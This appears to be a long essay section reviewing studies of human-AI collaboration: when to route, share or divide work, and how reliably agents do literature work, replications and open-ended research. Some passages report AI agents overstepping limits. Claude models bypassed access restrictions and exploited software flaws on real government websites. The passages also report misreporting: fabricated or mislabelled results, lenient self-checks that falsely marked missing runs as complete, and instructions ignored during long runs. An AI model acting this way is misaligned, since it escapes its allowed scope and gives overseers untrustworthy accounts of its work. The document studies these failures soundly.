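Confidence scores were clearly useful when a statistical model combined the person's and the machine's answers. On the most distorted images, Steyvers and colleagues' mixed pairs scored 74.8% with both partners' confidence, 73.8% without the person's and 70.1% without the machine's. This suggests that the scores contain useful information that people find hard to use. Asking researchers how sure they are takes little effort, and a lab that records the answers can later check how informative they were.

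### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

The 2026 update supports the 2024 result on relative strength only for augmentation. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger (*p* = 0.007 for the difference). The text of the update gives no figure for synergy by relative strength, so it doesn't show whether the loss of 0.54 with a stronger AI has grown or shrunk.

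When people are the stronger partner, a combination achieves synergy by beating people alone. If combinations no longer do so by a wide margin, the 2024 gain of 0.46 with stronger people may not carry over to generative AI. The evidence is limited because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and the AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, which makes the effects of relative strength and task type hard to separate.

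### Reasons to keep a weaker partner

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should take part if the AI is more accurate alone. Those reasons can be enough. Somebody has to answer for a published result or a treatment, and some decisions, such as whether an experiment is worth its risks, depend on values that an accuracy score leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

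The AI's solo score can also depend on work people did beforehand. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their 92% as support for diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case. Likewise, an agent that judges 100 tidy comparisons better than a researcher may owe part of its score to the people who designed them.

The earlier example of rare, serious errors assumed that the researcher always catches them, but a lower rate can be enough. Suppose that involving the researcher lowers accuracy by four points, as in the fake-review task, and that an ordinary error wastes 10 hours. Involving them then wastes an average of 0.4 hours per job. If one job in 1,000 contains an error that would waste 1,000 hours, such as a false result that other teams build on, those errors would waste an average of one hour per job. The researcher is then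 worth including, not counting their own time, if they catch more than 40% of these rare errors. An experiment with 30 items per person cannot measure that share, and neither can a lab's first few hundred jobs.

Peng and colleagues' exception suggests a role for the researcher that keeps this protection with less loss of accuracy. The researcher would overrule the agent only with proof that its answer is wrong, such as finding that the test problems were also in the training data. If the result were merely surprising, the researcher would ask for another run. People often feel certain when they are wrong, so the lab would need to define in advance what counts as proof.

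## When does dividing the work beat sharing it?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the person and the AI shared the whole task. Both worked on every case, and the person made the final decision. A lab can instead divide the work. It can split the task, so that each partner does different subtasks of the same case. For example, the agent might run the statistics on a comparison while the researcher judges whether the training runs were set up fairly. Or it can route cases, so that the agent handles some comparisons alone and the researcher handles the rest alone.

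Most of the losses from sharing come from the difficulty of deciding whether to accept the other partner's answer. Routing each case to one partner avoids that decision, but somebody has to know beforehand which partner is better at which cases.

### Decisions and creative tasks

In their 2024 data, Vaccaro and colleagues compared decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, with creation tasks, which have open-ended answers. On decision tasks, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27, 95% interval −0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006).

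Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that dividing the work explains this result. Making a good picture takes an idea and then a lot of routine filling in, and a person and an AI can each do the part that suits them, even if nobody planned it that way. In most of the decision experiments, however, both partners made the complete decision.

There is a duller explanation, which is that people were usually the stronger partner in the creation tasks. Combinations do better when people are stronger, and the averages for different kinds of answer follow that pattern closely:

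| Kind of answer | Effect sizes | Combination against the better partner | Against people alone | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| One of several categories | 180 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Yes or no | 132 | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| A number | 24 | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.77 |

In the top two rows, the combination beat the AI by more than it beat people, so people were stronger than the AI on average. In the bottom two rows, the AI was stronger. Decision tasks with several categories show no average loss, although they involve decisions just as yes-or-no tasks do. This would be surprising if the kind of task mattered a great deal in itself.

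The creation result is also old. Vaccaro and colleagues found in the 2026 update that people and generative AI performed about equally on creation tasks, so a gain that depended on people being the better writers may no longer exist.

### Experiments that divided the work

Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. Their four effect sizes average *g* = 0.22, compared with −0.24 for all the others, but the interval around 0.22 runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss.

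The individual experiments are more informative than the average. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave an AI feedback on particular features before it made the assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time with this feedback and 87% without it, while therapists alone were right 75% of the time. In another, an AI sorted images and predicted how well a person would do on each one. It kept the images where its own confidence was higher than its prediction for the person, and passed the rest to the person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

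In the third experiment, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8). The AI was worse at drafting than people were, and their editing did not fully make up for its weaker first drafts. The two successful experiments reversed the usual roles, with the AI making the final assessment in one and deciding who would answer in the other.

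The pooled gain of 0.22 over the better partner is not a reliable figure. The same four effect sizes give a smaller average gain, 0.16, over people alone. In raw scores, a combination cannot beat the better partner by more than it beats people alone. The two estimates can show this pattern because they scale and weight the experiments differently, which matters when there are only four effect sizes.

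The 2026 update has more data and a more encouraging result. Experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and more synergy (*p* = 0.031). But these findings come from the same set of tests as the result on explanations, which were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With two tests, the threshold would be 0.025, and the synergy result would miss it. The augmentation result would remain significant with up to about ten tests.

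Experiments that divide the work may also use easier tasks or better-designed tools, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. The recent work they cite on allocating subtasks includes a preprint by Gu, Li and Zhu (2026) on "automation cliffs" in decision workflows.

### Learning to defer

Dividing cases between people and AI requires a way to decide which of them handles each case. In a method called *learning to defer*, the AI learns from past cases when to answer and when to pass a case to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the learning-to-defer problem in 2018.

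Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two components together. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the person. The pair makes an error if the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, or if it passes the case on and the person gets it wrong. If all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free, the best rule for a case *x* is to defer whenever

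P(person is right | *x*) > P(AI is right | *x*)

The AI should pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right, not whenever the AI is unsure. An AI that is 60% likely to be right should keep the case if the person is only 55% likely to be right, and an AI at 90% should pass it on if the person is at 97%. If the person's time also matters, their advantage has to be large enough to justify the time they would spend.

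The rule is easy to state but hard to learn. Training methods need a score that improves gradually, but an answer is either right or wrong, so a small adjustment to the model usually changes nothing. Mozannar and Sontag devised a smooth substitute and proved that it is *consistent*, which means roughly that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that if the model can represent only a limited range of rules, this and similar early methods may miss a perfect rule even when it is within that range. Later methods address this, and some can choose among several experts.

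All of them need examples of the person's own decisions, so a lab that has kept only its final conclusions, without recording what each person thought, has nothing to train on.

### What routing can gain

Suppose the lab has a new batch of 100 comparisons, of which 60 are routine and 40 are hard. The agent judges 95% of the routine ones correctly and the researcher 85%. On the hard ones, the agent is right 60% of the time and the researcher 80%.

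- The agent alone gets 57 + 24 = 81 right.
- The researcher alone gets 51 + 32 = 83 right.
- With the routine comparisons going to the agent and the hard ones to the researcher, they get 57 + 32 = 89 right.

This is synergy, and the researcher has to look at only 40 comparisons. If a share *m* of each kind goes to the wrong partner, the score falls to 89 − 14*m*. The advantage over the researcher alone disappears at *m* = 6/14, or about 43%. Tossing a coin for each comparison would misroute 50% and score 82, so a router at the break-even point is only slightly better than chance. Sending a hard comparison to the agent loses 0.2 correct answers on average, twice as much as sending a routine one to the researcher.

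The best division can also change abruptly. If a new model got 79% of the hard comparisons right, the researcher should still do all 40, but at 81% the researcher should do none, even though the total score would hardly change. A lab that had organised its week around those comparisons would need to notice that the best division had changed.

### People are bad at delegating

Many labs would let the researcher decide which tasks go to the AI, since the researcher is in charge. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether people or an AI would make this decision better. They had 449 online workers each classify 100 photographs into ten possible classes. Some workers could hand a photograph to an AI without seeing its answer. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy and were paid for every correct answer, whether it came from them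 or the AI.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect routing | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people who could not, and they did worse than the AI alone. The AI used a simple rule, delegating to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people. It had no information about which photographs people found difficult, but it still achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain. The combined result was worse than the AI's own score for only 3 of the 146 people it was paired with.

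Fügener and colleagues looked for the reason in a follow-up experiment with 453 workers. People delegated the photographs they felt unsure about, so dislike of the AI was not the problem. But on photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, people's certainty had almost no relation to how hard the photograph was. The researchers call this a lack of *metaknowledge*, which means knowing what one knows.

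Teaching people a good rule for delegating helped only a little. When the instructions advised them to delegate unless they were certain, they gave the AI 34% of the photographs, up from 13%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software enforced the rule, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. In a third experiment, people saw the correct answer after every photograph but delegated no better.

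*Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI* identified four types of delegator in a similar task, who differed in how much they delegated and how accurately they assessed themselves. A lab might have a researcher who delegates well, but it would have to test its researchers to find out.

The 87% should be treated with some caution because Fügener and colleagues calculated it afterwards, by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had classified all 100 photographs. Nobody spent an hour classifying only the photographs that the AI had found difficult, which might be more interesting or more tiring. The AI's confidence scores were also unusually accurate. They implied that it would get 76.9 photographs right, and it got 77. When Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of the photographs, the AI's accuracy dropped to 54% and people's was 48%, but routing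 still reached about 63% at the best threshold. This suggests that routing can also help with harder images, though a research agent's confidence in its conclusions could be much less reliable.

### Which cases are worth sharing?

Assigning each case to either a person or the AI gives up the chance that the two could do better on it together. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) shows that the choice between dividing and sharing the work depends on two kinds of complementarity. The more the person and the AI differ in which cases they handle well (*between-task* complementarity), the more it helps to let the AI work alone on some of them. Giving people the AI's advice helps more when they are better at telling good advice from bad on the same case (*within-task* complementarity).

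Let *P* be the person's accuracy on some kind of case and *A* the AI's. Let *a* be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and *b* the chance that a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. If their errors are independent, a person with advice has an accuracy of

*A*[*P* + *a*(1 − *P*)] + (1 − *A*)*P*(1 − *b*)

Comparing this with *P* and with *A* gives two limits. They apply to *R*, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's:

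- If *R* is below *b*/*a*, the person should work alone.
- If *R* is between *b*/*a* and (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), the person should decide with the AI's advice.
- If *R* is above (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), the AI should work alone.

In the lab's batch, *R* is about 3.4 for routine comparisons and 0.4 for hard ones. Suppose the researcher accepts 60% of the correct advice that would help and 30% of the wrong advice that would hurt. Sharing is then worthwhile only if *R* is between 0.5 and 1.75, so the researcher should share neither kind of comparison. If the researcher accepted 80% and 10% instead, the range would be 0.125 to 4.5, and both kinds would be worth sharing.

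| Arrangement | Right out of 100 | Comparisons the researcher judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 81 | 0 |
| Researcher alone | 83 | 100 |
| Shared, with a researcher who accepts 60% and 30% | 86 | 100 |
| Routed by difficulty | 89 | 40 |
| Shared, with a researcher who accepts 80% and 10% | 92 | 100 |

Dividing the work beats sharing it when the strengths of the person and the AI differ a lot from case to case and the person is a mediocre judge of advice. Sharing is better when the person is a good judge, or when the two are about equally good at the case. Even with a good judge, sharing takes 60 more comparisons to get three more correct answers.

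Fügener and colleagues tried out their rule in a simulation, using data from another experiment with the same kind of photographs. In this data people averaged about 68% alone. The online appendix, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, gives the gain over that baseline in percentage points, for everyone and for subgroups:

| People in the simulation | AI does everything | People do everything with advice | Mixed roles |
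|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Strengths differ strongly from the AI's | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Strengths are similar to the AI's | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Better than the AI | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Much worse than the AI | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

(Each subgroup's gain is relative to that subgroup's own performance without AI.)

Sharing produced synergy here, but varying the AI's role by photograph did much better. The best plan gave the AI the 64 photographs that were easiest for it and had one person judge each of the next 16 with its advice. The time saved went to the 20 hardest, each judged by four or five people without AI. Of the 19.5-point gain, about 17 points came from replacing people where the AI was better and 3 from reassigning those people, while giving advice added nothing overall.

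*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. In its online experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. People gave it too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

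Photographs and factual claims are easy to divide because each can be judged separately. Some research work is like this, such as deciding which of 2,000 papers belong in a review, but much of it can't be judged in separate pieces.

### The objection from coordination

The idea of giving each job to whoever does it better dates back to at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues wrote a report on air traffic control. They listed what people did better than machines, such as noticing patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines did better, such as repetitive work, fast responses and calculation. Engineers have used "Fitts lists" to allocate work ever since.

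Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the approach in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (The first part stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that such lists treat a job as separate pieces, as if a machine could take over one without changing the others. In practice, people then have to tell the machine what to do, keep track of what it is doing and fit its output into their own work. Dekker and Woods thought designers should worry less about who does what and more about how people and machines work together.

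*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes research teams whose members each worked with an AI assistant. Participants asked for better ways to share context with teammates and combine their separate sessions, and two teams wanted the tools integrated so that they could stop copying and pasting. Every team asked for the stages to run one after another rather than in parallel. Parallel stages are less efficient than they look on a plan, because someone has to reconcile the results. The paper proposes that AI help by connecting different researchers' work, flagging conflicts and sending important claims to the team for a decision.

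*Human Tool* (2026) goes further, arguing that making people decide when to involve AI and how to use its output adds coordination work and wastes the AI's strengths, and that the AI should instead coordinate the work and call on people where it needs them. Fügener and colleagues' results support this for routing photographs. People lose some control, as they acknowledge, because the AI decides which cases a person sees.

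How much the objection matters depends on how the work is divided. Routing independent cases needs little coordination. If the researcher takes 10 minutes per comparison, judging 40 instead of 100 saves 10 hours, and there is still a net saving if picking up each comparison from the agent adds less than 15 minutes. Splitting a single task needs more coordination, because one partner's output becomes the other's input. A researcher judging whether an experiment was fair may need to know how the agent cleaned the data, and may have to redo much of the analysis to find out.

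Dividing the work can also change how good each partner is. The researcher scored 80% on hard comparisons while also judging routine ones. After a year of seeing only hard cases, they may have a weaker sense of what an ordinary result looks like. Neither a Fitts list nor a deferral rule trained on last year's records would account for this change.

### Is allocation the deciding factor?

Some good experiments support the view that results depend mainly on who does which part, but the pooled evidence for it is thin. In the 2024 data, the difference in synergy between experiments with and without a division of labour was 0.46, which was not significant. Relative strength is a much better-supported moderator. The difference between experiments where people were stronger and those where the AI was stronger was 1.00, based on all 370 effect sizes.

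Dividing the work and sharing it are largely compatible, since a good allocation uses each partner's relative strengths case by case. In the simulation, mixed roles brought large gains for people whose strengths differed from the AI's. For people whose strengths were similar to the AI's, or who were much worse than it, mixing roles did no better than letting the AI do everything. If one partner is better at every part, a division of labour can produce synergy only by saving time or by having the two work together on cases where the person can improve on the AI's answer.

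Relative strength, then, seems to limit how much a team can gain, and allocation determines how much of that gain it gets. Allocation still deserves attention because it is the part a lab can change right away. Good allocation can also make a weaker partner useful. The researcher in the example could be worse than the agent overall and still be the right person for the hard comparisons.

To divide work well, a lab needs separate scores for its researcher and its agent on each kind of work, not just an overall score for each. If the lab scored both on the 100 comparisons in the example, the margin of error would be about 20 points for the researcher's 20-point lead on the hard comparisons and about 11 points for the agent's 10-point lead on the routine ones. The lab would need around 200 comparisons of each kind to be reasonably sure that it had assigned each kind to the better partner, and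 it would have to score the agent again whenever the model changed.

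## Which parts of a research project can agents do reliably on their own?

On their own, agents are most reliable at searching the literature, extracting numbers from papers and getting experiments to run. They are much worse at deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an approach. Reliability roughly declines from the early stages of a project, where agents gather information, to the later ones, where they make decisions. It also declines as errors become harder to spot. A lab needs to know which pattern better explains the difference, because the two lead to different advice about some tasks. For example, a literature search comes early, but nobody may notice its gaps. Choosing the next training run is a decision, but a test score can settle it overnight.

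### Finding papers and extracting data

For the October 2026 meta-analysis that found augmentation without synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues set the criteria in advance, assembled a first set of 1,759 records and built the pipeline. Agents then did nearly everything else:

| Step | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Followed citations to and from every included paper | 15,495 records |
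| Screening | Judged titles and abstracts against the criteria | 2,403 papers |
| Full-text review | Found a readable copy and judged the whole paper | 420 papers |
| Extraction | Recorded means, standard deviations, sample sizes and features of each study | 1,955 effect sizes |

Two OpenAI models did the screening, full-text review and data extraction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audited them by rechecking a random sample of 30 papers at each step. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The screening disagreements were borderline cases. The full-text disagreements arose where Claude could not access the paper, so they are weak evidence that the original decisions were wrong.

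This is encouraging, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two models make yes-or-no screening decisions on the same 100 papers. If both are right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 90 papers. They also agree on 90 if they make the same mistake on 15 papers and each makes 5 further mistakes alone, but then each is right only 80% of the time. Someone who sees only the agreement rate can't tell these cases apart. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that models from different families may make similar errors. They also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, but describe this as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

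Samples of 30 are also too small to reveal rare errors, such as eligible papers that the screening agent rejected. The agent rejected about 13,000 records. If 1% of those were eligible, the meta-analysis would include 420 papers but miss about 130. A random sample of 30 decisions would contain about 25 rejections, and there would be a more than 75% chance that none of them was a mistake. The missing papers would barely change the average if they resembled the included ones, but they would matter if the agent had consistently missed one kind of study.

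Comparing models with people gives a more direct measure of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a 2025 test in which Jansen and colleagues had eight language models extract data from thousands of studies and compared the results with human researchers' coding. Together the models took less than an hour, while a person would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours at least, or over three years of full-time work. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable and was consistently lower than the human coders'. The comparison assumes that the human coders were right, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been human errors. The models were also older than those in the 2026 pipeline.

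A lab could spend some of the time it saves on extracting the unreliable variables by hand. If those variables made up a fifth of the data, this would take about 1,300 hours and still save 5,200. But the lab would first have to find out which variables were unreliable, by comparing some of the models' answers with careful human coding.

Assessing the quality of a study can be harder for models than finding facts in it. In one test that Macnamara describes, ChatGPT was 97% accurate at assessing whether a trial had kept clinicians from knowing which treatment each patient received, but only 57% accurate at assessing whether the trial had generated its random assignments properly. In slightly more than half of the errors, a model found the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the rest, it missed or misidentified the evidence.

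A model given only a paper's PDF will also miss material that a careful reviewer would look up, such as supplementary files, preregistrations and earlier versions. Macnamara warns that researchers may then believe they have considered everything when they have considered only what the model was given.

### Running experiments

Replication is a useful test of analysis and execution because the original researchers have already made most of the decisions. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems written specifications of eight award-winning machine learning papers. Each specification contained the hypotheses, experimental design, measures of success and key findings. The systems had to fill in the remaining details and produce a paper.

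The 48 attempts yielded 37 papers of acceptable length, and automated reviewers accepted 10 of those. Three human experts reviewed each of the 10. The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews and concluded that no system reliably produced publishable papers. The rate might have been higher among the 27 papers that the automated reviewers rejected.

These results are a poor guide to current agents because most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. Two of the eight papers were also position papers, which argue for a view and may have offered little to replicate. The finding about cost may last longer. The human experts rated the cheapest system higher than the most expensive one, which had processed 38 times as much input, so a lab can't assume that more computing will produce a more trustworthy replication.

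Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. These included submitting forms, exploiting basic software flaws to run commands and bypassing access restrictions, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

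### Six days on an unpublished question

Open-ended research requires many more decisions than replication. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make these decisions, using the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper and couldn't find the answer online. The paper's authors, who had spent months thinking about the question, then graded the result as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

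Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional compute credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

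The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents nevertheless completed all the engineering without help. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and compiled finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors they could not resolve. The agents' literature reviews also impressed the graders, who found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas.

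The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes from the agents' logs. The first was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets and treated a negative result as a refutation. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the tabular agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

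The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the graders later did, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to fundamental objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

The agents' third failure was not backtracking far enough. They reran individual experiments but never restarted the project from a different idea. The tabular agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining five days on a paper about its negative result.

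The agents also managed their time and model credits badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time.

The last failure mode was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions during a long run. Both agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

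Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the model or the original software had caused the problems. This agent did clearly better at finding data, locating a data set with a real-world shift. But it too relied on underpowered experiments and produced no novel contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

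Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would fail on both of these a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Some members of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are well short of acceptable, and the specific criticisms are hard to attribute to taste, since the AI reviewers made many of them too.

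The study's design may have made the agents look worse by requiring a paper and giving them no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But the unspent credits suggest that a larger budget would not have helped much. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the team, call the findings tentative and say they plan to test more papers and newer models.

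### Do newer models do better?

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the closest available follow-up, covers more questions and includes several newer models. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers for the agents to carry out. The topics ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics, and every study could be done in code. The scientists also specified the conditions a good follow-up had to meet, and the agents saw all of these before starting. An agent therefore didn't have to choose a question or work out what would count as success, but it still had to choose a method and design the experiments.

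Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, with no time limit and up to five relaunches to finish incomplete work. None of the 135 papers met every condition. An AI judge graded them on integrity (whether the paper was an honest account of the work) and on the scientists' requirements for content and results. These are the results for the OpenAI and Anthropic models:

| Model | Papers meeting every integrity condition | Integrity conditions met | Scientists' requirements met |
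|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |

The headline score of zero makes the agents look worse than the other columns do, because a single failed condition makes the whole paper count as a failure. If a paper had 40 conditions and an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each, independently, the agent would meet all of them only 13% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success on 4 of its 15 papers. The newest model from each company did much better than its predecessors, so there is no sign that agents have reached a limit.

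The poor integrity results for Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict with the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, who read the code and logs of their Opus 4.8 agents and saw no attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Part of the explanation is that Lee and colleagues also count a mismatch between a paper and its code as an integrity failure, whether or not it makes the results look better. This was the most common problem, affecting 90 papers. Instructions may matter too. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent was told to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases the team found of subagents inventing or misreporting a result.

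Many of the wrong numbers in the 135 papers were probably real results that had been mislabelled. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, run or measure than the paper claimed. In the maths-training project, for example, an agent might report the seventh run's score as the ninth's. The error is probably innocent, but it could still lead the lab to choose the wrong training method.

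Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge regrade 30 papers. It ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order as the first judge but passed twice as many papers on integrity. The figure of 11 out of 15 for GPT-6 Astra is therefore approximate, especially because GPT-6 Astra was also the first judge.

The papers also fell short of the scientists' requirements, but not equally often on each kind:

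| Requirement | Papers that fell short, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Files and records | 128 |
| Method or protocol | 120 |
| Analysis or explanation | 104 |
| Scientific targets | 83 |
| Literature and originality | 63 |

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program that used the same faulty schedule to check that every run was complete. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on that result even though four planned runs were missing.

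In 34 of the attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but moved on without trying to fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its new method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three further materials, but it wrote the paper anyway. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same reluctance to start again, so this weakness has persisted in at least some newer models. An agent's slower attempts were no better on average than its faster ones.

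Agents that choose their own questions also seem to produce work that is more correct than novel. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers by such agents. One gave average marks of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, and the other gave 3.8 and 2.2. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. Marks from AI reviewers are weak evidence of a paper's quality, but both models rated correctness well above novelty.

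### Peer review and goals with a score

Some agents have done better than these results suggest. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three papers written by The AI Scientist to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

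This shows that an agent can produce a publishable workshop paper, but not that it can do so regularly. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the other two papers fell short. People also chose the most promising work at each stage, though they edited none of it. Yamada and colleagues judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The workshop welcomed interesting negative results, and the successful paper reported one. The agents in the shadow evaluations also got negative results, but their graders wanted progress on the question.

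Yamada and colleagues also found that newer models wrote better papers, according to an automated reviewer. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' results, papers improved when the system had more computing for its experiments. Overall, the automated reviewer matches human decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another, but it is much more lenient. It accepted about half of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers had rejected. In an earlier comparison between two human committees, one accepted 17% of the papers the other had rejected. The upward trend is probably real, because *Into the Unknown* found a similar one, but the scores are not a good guide to how close the papers are to acceptance.

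Giving the agent a narrower job helps. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and its code and tries to improve on the paper's method. An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, while earlier systems scored between 2.75 and 3.30. But Miyai and colleagues still report citation problems, misinterpreted results and descriptions of work that never happened.

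Agents have succeeded most clearly on tasks where a program scores every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In one, agents looked for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, they found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and outperformed people who had worked on the problem for a limited time. A third system improved the software that runs automated experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on such problems. Mathematical proof is the extreme case, since software can check every step.

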